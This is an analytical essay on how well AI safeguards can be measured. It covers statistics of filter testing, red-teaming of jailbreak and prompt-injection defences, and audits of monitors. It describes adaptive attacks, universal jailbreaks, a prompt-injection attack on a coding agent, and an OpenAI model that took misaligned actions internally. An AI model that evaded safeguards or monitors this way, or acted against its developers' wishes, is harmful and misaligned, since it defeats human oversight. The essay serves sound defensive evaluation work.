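They also don't show where in the range the true value lies, but Anthropic's training method suggests it is towards the lower end. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Claude learned self-assessment from examples labelled by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. A second stage of training rewarded it partly for giving priority scores close to that model's. The report points out that Claude will not detect harm in areas where Mythos Preview has a blind spot. If the classifier used as the reference standard has the same blind spots, self-assessment will catch few of the conversations that the reference misses, and the test will not reveal any of them.

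In an Anthropic experiment across four model sizes, with the false-positive rate held at 1%, the catch rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. Larger models may be better at recognising harm, or they may be better at reproducing the reference's verdicts. In a more informative experiment, Anthropic removed every example of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and self-assessment still flagged these harms almost as often as before. It can therefore recognise kinds of misuse that it wasn't trained to flag. It also found misuse that other methods had missed, so its blind spots are probably not identical to theirs.

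Mistakes by the stronger classifier can also make self-assessment look worse than it is. Some of the 22% that self-assessment failed to flag may be harmless conversations that the stronger classifier flagged by mistake, and some of self-assessment's "false positives" may be real harm that the stronger classifier missed. The 94% for high-priority cases is reassuring, since those matter most, but if the stronger classifier also set the priorities, that group leaves out any serious harm it rated as minor.

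Experts could settle part of this by labelling a sample of the conversations that only one of the two systems flagged. To find harm that both systems missed, they would also need to read a random sample of the conversations that neither flagged. If one in 10,000 of those were harmful, the experts would have to read about 10,000 to find each one.

### How many clean tests are enough

Even with perfect labels, a test on a limited number of cases leaves some uncertainty. If the imaginary filter stops 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%. A test with no misses still sets only an upper limit on the miss rate.

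Let $p$ be the chance that the filter misses a harmful request. If $n$ tests are independent, the chance that it misses none of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would be a 5% fluke:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a mechanism misses nothing in n tests, developers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show a miss rate below one in 10,000, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a miss, and more if any misses occur.

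| Misses found | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Tests needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 63,000 |

By the same rule, the filter advertised as 100% effective after 940 correct answers could still be wrong on about one in 310 queries of the same kind. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's makers held back 156 requests for a final test, so even a perfect result would leave room for a miss rate of 1.9%. Small differences between filters are just as uncertain. CeSIA found that letting three models vote raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94% on a preliminary set of 100 harmful and harmless prompts. That difference is at most four prompts and could easily be chance.

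The rule assumes that the tests are independent, and tests of AI safeguards seldom are. If a tester takes 300 harmful questions and rewords each one 100 times, that makes 30,000 tests. But a filter that recognises one wording of a question will probably recognise most of the others, so the later versions add little information. Survey statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

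where $m$ is the number of versions of each question and $\rho$ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With $\rho = 0.5$, the 30,000 tests are worth about 594 independent ones, and the upper limit on the miss rate is about one in 200 instead of one in 10,000.

SingGuard-NSFA's benchmark for user queries contains 29,474 harmful cases, almost exactly the number needed to claim a miss rate below one in 10,000. The cases cover 160 detailed types of risk. In the worst case, where the filter catches either all or none of the queries of each type, a perfect score would count as only 160 independent tests, and the upper limit on the miss rate would again be 1.9%. The effective number of tests is presumably between 160 and 29,474, and a developer can narrow that range by publishing how often the filter gives different verdicts on similar cases.

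The tests must also resemble the requests the filter will receive in use. A filter could pass 30,000 independent tests in English and still miss half of the harmful requests in Swahili.

### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers who write software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem long ago. In the early 1990s, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. At that limit, the system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

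Another approach is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 after six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

Combining several safeguards does not avoid the need for very large tests. Two filters that each miss one harmful request in 1,000 will together miss only one in a million if their mistakes are independent. But Butler and Finelli argue that, for separately written versions of a program, experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. Testing the pair of filters directly would take three million harmful requests with no misses.

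In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the British researcher Littlewood concludes that only "relatively modest" levels of software reliability can be justified scientifically. He and Lorenzo Strigini showed that even a long run of tests without a failure gives limited assurance about later tests. If testers start by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then see $n$ tests without a failure, the chance that the next $n$ will also be free of failures is $(n+1)/(2n+1)$, or about one half.

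Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. Butler and Finelli also accept that engineers can quantify reliability for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly.

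AI filters come close to that exception. Suppose a service receives 100 harmful requests a day, and its developer wants the filter to miss fewer than one every ten years. Showing that the miss rate is below one in 365,000 would take about 1.1 million tests without a miss. At a tenth of a second each, a computer could run them in 31 hours. But the developer would also need 1.1 million independent, correctly labeled harmful requests, and no published test set is nearly that large. Showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 such requests, which a team of experts could produce.

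Researchers are also trying to estimate rare failures from fewer tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs too rare to appear in an ordinary random sample. One of their methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for the search. If testers make failing inputs 1,000 times as common as in normal use and find ten failures in 10,000 tests, each counts as a thousandth of a failure, and the estimate is one in a million. The other method, activation extrapolation, fits a curve to the scores the model uses to pick its next word, then extends the curve to estimate the rare probability. Importance sampling worked better, and both beat plain random testing. The experiments used small models and inputs with an exactly specified distribution, but developers have no such specification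 for what users will type.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) covers broader kinds of behaviour. It uses the probability that a given query will draw a harmful answer from the model, and extrapolates from the queries with the highest probabilities. For example, the worst query in a sample of 1,000 might have a one in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, and the worst in a sample of 10,000 might have a one in 1,000 chance. If that trend continued, the worst of a million queries would draw a harmful answer about one time in ten. The smaller sample would help predict this even though it would probably contain no harmful answers.

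Like the rule of three, such a forecast assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the sample, but an adaptive attacker keeps looking for a query that works.

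## What does red-teaming show, and what does it leave open?

A filter's catch rate on fixed test cases is a poor guide to how it will do against an attacker who keeps changing blocked requests until one gets through. Suppose the imaginary developer's filter catches 95% of harmful requests, and an attacker tries 50 approaches that each have an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. The attacker can then reuse that approach for later questions, and the filter will catch almost none of them, even though it still scores 95% on the test set.

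Real attackers may do better than this because they learn something about the filter from each refusal, or worse because the developer may close their accounts long before the fiftieth try. A test on fixed cases cannot show which will happen. Developers therefore also use red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguard. Red-teaming is most informative when the attacks are adaptive, meaning that the testers design or adjust them to defeat that particular safeguard.

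### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, retested 12 published defences. Some aim to stop jailbreaks, and others prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but their tests had used fixed sets of old attacks or generic attack programs with little computing power.

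Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and allowed themselves plenty of computing power. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Against two of them, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a third, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four filters still failed 71% of the time.

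One study used three kinds of automated attack and an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants succeeded in all of them. This result compares one program with the combined efforts of many people, so it doesn't show that a typical tester would beat the program.

The percentages also don't predict how well a company's full set of safeguards would do, because Nasr and colleagues tested each defence by itself, using the attack they thought most likely to work. They consider filters worth having, because filters stop some unsophisticated attackers. But their results make it hard to treat a near-zero success rate for old attacks as evidence about new ones.

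Anthropic's own tests show a similar gap, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (智东西, 2026). The company uses classifiers to stop people from extracting its models' hidden reasoning. As it improved them, the share of a fixed set of attacks that they missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, almost 80-fold. Anthropic also tested them with an automated attacker that adapts to each refusal, which needed only about three times as many requests as before to get a serious leak in half of its sessions. Both tests showed real improvement, but the first alone would suggest that the problem was nearly solved.

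### What a reader needs to know about the testers

Suppose the imaginary developer reports that red-teamers spent 400 hours on its filter and never got past it. Ten chemists who know how such filters work could have spent 40 hours each, or 400 members of the public could have spent an hour each. The members of the public would mostly have repeated one another's first ideas. The total therefore means little unless the developer also reports how many testers there were, how skilled they were and how long the most persistent ones worked.

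Red-teaming results also depend on how much access testers have. Some testers see only whether the filter blocks a message, while others get its scores and design documents. One defence in the twelve-defence study relies on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. An automated attack built without information about the check succeeded 76% of the time, and one built with information about how the defence worked succeeded 95% of the time. Giving testers more access than a real attacker would have makes the test stricter and can lead to better repairs. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how American and British government testers found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most questions in a forbidden area. Anthropic responded by redesigning its safeguards instead of patching that one flaw.

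Incentives affect when testers stop. Testers paid by the hour may have little reason to continue once the obvious ideas have failed. Those offered a prize for each success may stop as soon as their answers are good enough to win, even if they could have got more.

The developer must also define success. If the testers get vague answers to six of ten questions, the filter has failed under one definition and held under another. Even a technique that gets past a filter can leave the attacker with worse answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two techniques that had worked against an Anthropic filter. On a set of difficult science questions, the model was right 74% of the time in normal use, but only 32% with one technique and 49% with the other. Counting every answer that gets through will therefore overstate the harm.

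### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more about the red-teaming of its Constitutional Classifiers than most developers publish about any safeguard. The classifiers are filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a model writes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first large test, a bounty programme that paid outsiders for successful attacks. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. The company told them how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. For most of the programme, participants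 could try once more after learning which of their answers had counted, which is more feedback than a real attacker would get.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Nine succeeded on more than six, but when the graders required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report succeeded on more than five. Many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the classifiers, so their answers were probably less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. One report seemed to succeed on every question because a programming error, which an integration test could have found, let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

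In its summaries, Anthropic reports more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming. This is roughly the low end of Sharma and colleagues' estimate of 3,242 to 7,417 hours, which they based on usage logs and participants' own reports. Their central estimate is 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant.

The tested prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons and tested it automatically on synthetic jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate of these attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and increased the computation required by 23.7%.

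The thousands of hours of red-teaming therefore tested a different system from the one with the low refusal rate. The 4.4% comes from fixed attacks, some of them designed to get past classifiers, but none adjusted in response to this version's refusals. The researchers also chose the thresholds partly by how many of a set of jailbreak attempts they caught, so the result may look better than it would on new attempts.

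In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a model protected by the classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one. If Anthropic had ended the challenge after five days, it would have reported no complete success.

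The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed flaws. It announced cash prizes only on the third day, so the prizes, as well as the extra time, may have contributed to the late successes.

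The programmer and writer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the bounty's definition of success, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose the universal standard because a novice would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon. In their simple model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For a project with ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. That is a good reason to worry most about universal jailbreaks when the attacker is a novice. But an expert who lacks only one step has a 60% chance of getting it in the same model, so Willison's objection holds for such an attacker. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks.

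### Later versions of the classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions of the system in further bounty programmes, with eight questions each. They counted a flaw as high-risk if one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
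| Cheap classifier, with a better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The production version refused only 0.05% of live traffic in a month-long trial. In about 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Testers had found four such attacks against the earlier design, after an average of 27 hours each.

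The falling rates in the last column are encouraging but less certain than they look. If the production version were no better than the earlier design, testers would find about 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, but about 12% of the time they would find one or none by chance. The true uncertainty is larger because attempts by the same person are not independent and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some of the programmes.

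The bounty's results also depend on who took part. No participant found an attack that got full answers to all eight questions from the third version in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

By 2026, human testers were finding few weaknesses in the safeguards they tested. 智东西 reports that in one bounty on Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers, participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions. In a test of cybersecurity safeguards, two outside expert teams sent more than 42,000 requests over 225 hours without finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. These results don't show whether the safeguards had become very strong or the testers were no longer skilled enough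 to find their weaknesses.

### The British government's testers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested safeguards from several companies, so it can compare them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the one with the stronger safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. It adds that every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

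The 40-fold figure doesn't hold for all models or all kinds of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Xander Davies of AISI said that companies have concentrated their efforts on some kinds of misuse, and that his team might need only about ten minutes to jailbreak a model for other requests. The time also varied by company, from about 30 minutes for some of the latest models to about five hours for others. A system card may therefore correctly report that a model strongly resists requests about weapons, even though people online quickly get the same model to produce abusive text.

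In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks even when its only feedback is whether the safeguard blocks a message. The institute believes it was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers, and the first to succeed against an OpenAI input classifier. This is a problem for anyone who relied on the 3,700 hours of the public challenge, which measured how well the classifiers resisted people working with the tools of early 2025, not how well they would resist an attacker with AISI's program a year later.

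AISI works with companies to fix such weaknesses, so an attack that it used successfully may no longer work. But its success supports the statement in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

### Claude Code's Auto Mode

A dispute in the summer of 2026 shows that a clean test result can greatly understate an attacker's chance of success. Auto Mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets the agent carry out most steps without asking the user for approval. That makes prompt injection more dangerous, because the user may not be watching when the agent reads planted instructions.

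Anthropic commissioned outside evaluators to test this risk. They ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. Willison (2026) quotes the result that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Auto Mode. He wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation.

On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in Auto Mode. Crosley (2026), in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that it succeeded in three of five runs. Two versions of a second attack succeeded in three of five and four of five runs. Rehberger warned that the samples were small and that the results were not a general success rate.

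By the rule of three, 720 independent tests without a successful attack would put the attack success rate below $3/720$, or about 0.4%. But if the ten runs of each scenario always ended the same way, only 72 of the tests would be independent, and the upper limit would be $3/72$, or about 4%. Rehberger's sample of five runs is far too small for a precise estimate, but its three successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95%, which is well above 4%.

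Both results can be correct. The upper limits apply to new scenarios of the same kind as the 72, chosen without regard to whether they defeat Auto Mode. Rehberger looked for a weakness in this product and then measured how often his attack exploited it. If only one in 10,000 possible scenarios defeated Auto Mode, a random sample of 72 would miss all of them more than 99% of the time, but an attacker who found one could use it repeatedly. Running 7,200 scenarios of the same kind would lower the upper limit to about 0.04% without making the attacker's search any harder.

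Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code by asking it to summarise a web page*. They therefore seem to disagree about what Auto Mode is supposed to prevent, and measuring a success rate cannot settle that. But for a user who wants to know whether a determined attacker could run code on their computer, Rehberger's few runs are more informative than the 720 clean ones, because they show that it is possible, at least in his set-up.

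### Automated red-teaming

Searching for weaknesses takes skilled people a long time, so developers have begun to use AI for it. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The company had compared its automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reported the result in October, and Anthropic published details of the system, called Anvil, in November.

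Anvil runs many copies of Claude in parallel, and each adjusts its attempts to the safeguard's responses. According to 智东西, Anthropic tested it on the same eight questions as the human testers, against three generations of classifiers, which made 24 combinations. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the humans in 23 combinations and an equally severe one in the other. It found jailbreaks that gave substantial harmful information in 24 to 48 hours, while people often failed to find comparable ones in weeks.

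This comparison is strong evidence that automated testing can find flaws that a bounty misses. It is weaker evidence about the exact size of the advantage, because the 24 combinations reuse eight questions and Anthropic both built Anvil and ran the comparison. Anthropic's researchers can also give Anvil starting strategies, so part of its success may come from earlier human work.

Human testers still contributed ideas of their own. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of the attacks into 54 types of strategy. Humans and Anvil both used 30 of them, only humans used 18, and only Anvil used six. The strategies that only humans used were less effective on average, with a median score of 0.38 against 0.65 for those only Anvil used. But a developer that replaced its human testers with Anvil would have missed a third of the types in this sample, and some of those might work better against a future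 classifier.

The cybersecurity tests had a different problem, which was how to define success. The outside experts tried 22 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11. Anthropic accepted only two of these, because it required the protected model to carry out every step of the attack itself. Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations under this rule, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours for each. The rule makes sense for testing one model's safeguards, but a real attacker doesn't have to follow it, so the experts' 11 successes may be closer to what an attacker could achieve.

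Outside evaluators can also automate such tests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such evaluation of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which used an open-source toolkit to apply four families of automated attack to 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A test that broad can reveal subjects a developer has neglected, while Anvil's long search on a few questions is better at finding the weak points of a strong safeguard.

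### Effort as a measure

If skilled testers can eventually defeat every safeguard, measuring how much effort that takes is more useful than asking whether it can be done. AISI reported a 40-fold difference in effort between two models that a pass-or-fail test would have labelled "vulnerable". Someone willing to spend an evening looking for a jailbreak may not spend three months on it, and a longer search gives the developer more time to notice. Estimating risk from effort, however, requires further assumptions about who the attackers are.

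The main objection is that the effort needed to break a safeguard depends as much on the attacker as on the safeguard, and attackers will have better AI next year. Anthropic's results support this. In the tests on hidden reasoning, human experts sent about 102,200 requests before their first serious leak, while Anvil sent 435. With similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks (95%) against protected models, while Anthropic's previous best automated attacker completed 75 (60%). The higher success rate came from a better attacker rather than a weaker safeguard. Anthropic also found that Anvil generally succeeds more often when it runs on a more capable Claude model.

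Attackers don't automatically get the same help. The safeguards on the Claude model that runs Anvil blocked 97% of the red-teaming sessions when Anthropic left them on, most at the first request. An attacker would need a capable model without such safeguards, or a way around them. This obstacle only delays the fall in the effort an attack takes, until a sufficiently capable model is available without safeguards.

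Comparing the same attacker with the safeguards on and off can keep effort figures useful for longer. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Anvil completed most tasks with 100 to 1,000 messages when the safeguards were off, and needed 1,000 to 10,000 when they were on. The largest increase was 28-fold. This ratio would stay the same if better AI made attackers ten times as efficient in both conditions, so it is a fairer way to compare two safeguards than hours of human work, which depend on the tools available at the time.

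But a ratio doesn't show whether the safeguard is good enough to deter anyone. Ten thousand messages would take a person months to type, but a program can send them in hours. A release decision should depend on how much effort an attack actually takes, which can fall while the ratio stays the same. Once a successful attacker publishes the technique, everyone else can use it with almost no effort.

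Effort is therefore the best of these measures for comparing safeguards, but an effort figure needs a date and a description of the attacker's tools, and it needs updating when better tools appear. Automated testing makes these updates practical. Anthropic has assembled 79 attack sessions for testing its hidden-reasoning classifiers. They cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours and still rank the classifier versions in the same order as the longer evaluation. A developer could run such a test on every new version and whenever a more capable attacking model becomes available. Because the sessions start from strategies that have already worked, the developer would still need people and longer searches to look for new ones.

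## How can anyone tell what a safeguard misses in use?

Red-teamers know every attack they tried, so they can count the ones that got through. Nobody has a complete list of the attacks on a safeguard in use. Staff see the conversations that a filter flags, but the harmful ones it misses are mixed in the logs with millions of harmless ones. A developer can therefore know exactly how many requests it blocked and how many accounts it banned without knowing what share of harmful requests the filter caught.

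Suppose the imaginary developer's chemical-weapons filter finds 600 harmful requests in March and 400 in April. Fewer people may have asked for help, or just as many may have asked, but a third of those the filter would have caught in March had learnt to phrase their requests differently. The counts are the same in both cases. Rising counts are just as ambiguous. ROOST, an organisation that makes free online-safety tools, points out in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that hotlines' figures on child abuse images reflect how much companies detect and report, not how much abuse there is. Better tools may raise the figures even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

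Developers can estimate what a safeguard misses by reading a random sample of unflagged traffic, planting test cases, replaying past incidents or comparing two detectors. Each method depends on assumptions that may be wrong.

### Random audits

In a random audit, experts read some of the conversations that the filter did not flag. Suppose a service handles a million conversations in a month. The filter flags 1,000 of them, and experts confirm that 600 of those are harmful. The experts then read 10,000 of the 999,000 unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and find five more harmful ones. They have read about one in 100, so each harmful conversation they found stands for about 100:

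$$\text{misses} \approx 5 \times \frac{999{,}000}{10{,}000} \approx 500$$

$$\text{catch rate} \approx \frac{600}{600 + 500} \approx 55\%$$

Five is a small number, and another random sample could easily have contained three or eight. The 95% confidence interval for a count of five runs from about 1.6 to 11.7, which corresponds to between 160 and 1,170 misses and a catch rate between 34% and 79%. Even with such a wide range, if the filter had scored 95% in the laboratory, the audit would show that it was doing much worse in use.

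A larger audit gives a narrower range. If the experts read 100,000 conversations and found 50 harmful ones, the range would shrink to between 48% and 62%. At five minutes per conversation, that would take about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of one person's work.

The experts can learn more from 10,000 readings by using the filter's scores. Suppose 9,000 of the unflagged conversations scored just below the threshold. The experts read 5,000 of those and 5,000 of the other 990,000. They find 222 harmful conversations in the first sample, which implies about 400 misses among the 9,000, and none in the second. By the rule of three, the 990,000 could still contain almost 600 misses, so the catch rate is between about 38% and 60%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from these lower-scoring conversations, and only more reading can reduce it.

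An audit also assumes that the experts judge correctly, and even a low error rate matters a great deal when harm is rare. If they wrongly call one harmless conversation in 2,000 harmful, they will report about five misses in 10,000 conversations even if the filter missed nothing. A second expert should therefore check every miss they report. Experts can also overlook harm, which makes the filter look better than it is. If they recognise only half of the harmful conversations in the sample, the filter really missed about 1,000, and its catch rate is 37.5% rather than 55%.

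The audit also intrudes on people's privacy, because staff have to read the conversations of users who have given no cause for suspicion. A developer could have an AI system read them instead, but the audit would then miss any harm that system cannot recognise.

### Planted cases and replays

Planted test cases can show that a monitor has stopped working, but they measure its catch rate only if they are as hard to catch as real cases. They are often easier, because the people who write them tend to think of the same phrasings as the people who trained the filter.

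Engineers can make planted cases more realistic by rewording harmful conversations from live traffic. They need to include both conversations that the filter caught and ones that it missed but an audit found. Using only the caught ones would make the test too easy, and using only the missed ones would make it too hard. In the audit example, the right mix would be about six caught to every five missed. The test would still leave out any kind of harm that neither the filter nor the auditors had noticed.

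Developers can test a safeguard on past incidents instead of invented cases. They can run the saved record of an incident through a monitor, or put the AI system back into the same situation and see whether the controls stop it. The second method tests more of the system, but the AI may behave differently the second time. OpenAI used this method on the long-task model whose internal use it had paused. IT Brief UK reports that the company replayed a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously taken misaligned actions (ones its developers did not want), and said the new controls caught far more of these actions. As with the Hugging Face records, this is better evidence that the controls had improved than that they would catch something new.

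Replays also tend to overstate the catch rate because a developer can replay only the incidents it knows about, and it often knows about them because the monitor caught them. Suppose a company's agents cause 100 incidents in a year and its monitor flags 60. Employees independently notice 20, of which the monitor had flagged 12. The company has records of 68 incidents. If it replays them all, the monitor will flag 60 again and score 88%, although its true catch rate is 60%. If the company replays only the 20 that employees noticed, the monitor will flag 12 and score 60%, which is correct.

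### Comparing two detectors

The employees in that example act as a second detector, and their reports can help estimate how many incidents nobody noticed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose one filter finds 80 harmful conversations, a second finds 50, and 40 of those conversations appear in both sets.

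| | Second filter finds it | Second filter misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter finds it | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| First filter misses it | 10 | ? | ? |
| Total | 50 | ? | ? |

The first filter found 40 of the second filter's 50 conversations, or 80%. If the 50 are a fair sample of all the harmful conversations, the first filter found 80% of those too. Its 80 finds are then 80% of the total, which must be about 100. In general, if the filters find $n_1$ and $n_2$ conversations and have $m$ in common,

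$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{80 \times 50}{40} = 100$$

The first filter catches about 80% of the conversations it should flag, and the second about 50%. Together they found 90 different conversations, so about ten got past both. Nobody had to read unflagged traffic to work this out.

The estimate depends on the filters making unrelated mistakes. Suppose there were another 60 harmful conversations in a language that neither filter handles. None of the known numbers in the table would change, and the formula would still give a total of 100. But the true total would be 160, and the catch rates would be 50% and 31% instead of 80% and 50%. Shared blind spots always make the estimated catch rates too high. A milder version of the problem arises whenever some cases are easier than others, because both filters tend to catch the easy ones.

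Filters that specialise in different kinds of harm cause the opposite error. If two filters caught only 20 of the same cases because one worked best on English and the other on Swahili, the formula would estimate a total of 200, which could be far too high. Such specialisation is less common than shared blind spots, because developers often train filters on similar data.

The best second detector is one that works differently from the first, such as user complaints or a record of which files an agent opened. According to Tech Policy Press, fewer than five classifiers for new child abuse images are commercially available, and two products, from Thorn and Google, account for most of the outside classifiers that platforms say they use. Two platforms that compare their results may therefore be using the same product.

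### How OpenAI tests its internal monitor

OpenAI uses several of these methods on the system that monitors its own agents. In March 2026, the company acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed on varied real traffic (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). By October, OpenAI was testing the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic and using red-teaming.

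An audit of live traffic can supply that measurement if the sample is random and the auditors can recognise what the monitor misses. Recorded incidents and simulated attacks cannot, because they cover only behaviour that OpenAI has already seen or imagined. Agents are harder to audit than chats because one session may include thousands of actions over many hours, and an action that looks suspicious by itself may be what the user asked for.

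Audits also seldom find rare events. If one session in 100,000 contained serious misbehaviour that the monitor missed, an audit of 10,000 sessions would find no such session about 90% of the time. Audits are better for measuring common, milder failures. Developers have to rely mainly on simulated attacks and red-teaming for the rare failures that worry people most, but these tests do not measure how often the monitor misses real misbehaviour.

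On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes another way to find failures that nobody anticipated. A reasoning model reads real conversations and looks for signs in the user's replies that the AI has done something wrong, even if the user hasn't noticed it. This could be a useful second detector, because a monitor that judges an agent's actions and a method that relies on users' reactions should miss partly different failures. The method suits failures that leave the user worse off, but it is much less suited to misuse, because someone who has just obtained instructions for a weapon will probably respond with satisfaction.

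### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

The CSAM classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026 comes with unusually detailed evidence, although several of the usual tests are unavailable for this kind of harm. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that American law prohibits red-teaming AI models with such material, even if it is simulated. The same law would presumably stop the company from planting test images. OpenAI also said that its experts review content for child abuse only when a classifier flags it. This limits how much private material staff see, but it also means those experts cannot randomly audit unflagged uploads.

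OpenAI therefore needed outside help with its offline evaluation, which tests the classifier on images that already have labels. It trained and tested the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American nonprofit that runs a national reporting hub. Much as in a replay, the images are real and the correct answers are known, so OpenAI can calculate a catch rate. But somebody found and reported these past cases, and abuse that people seldom report may look different.

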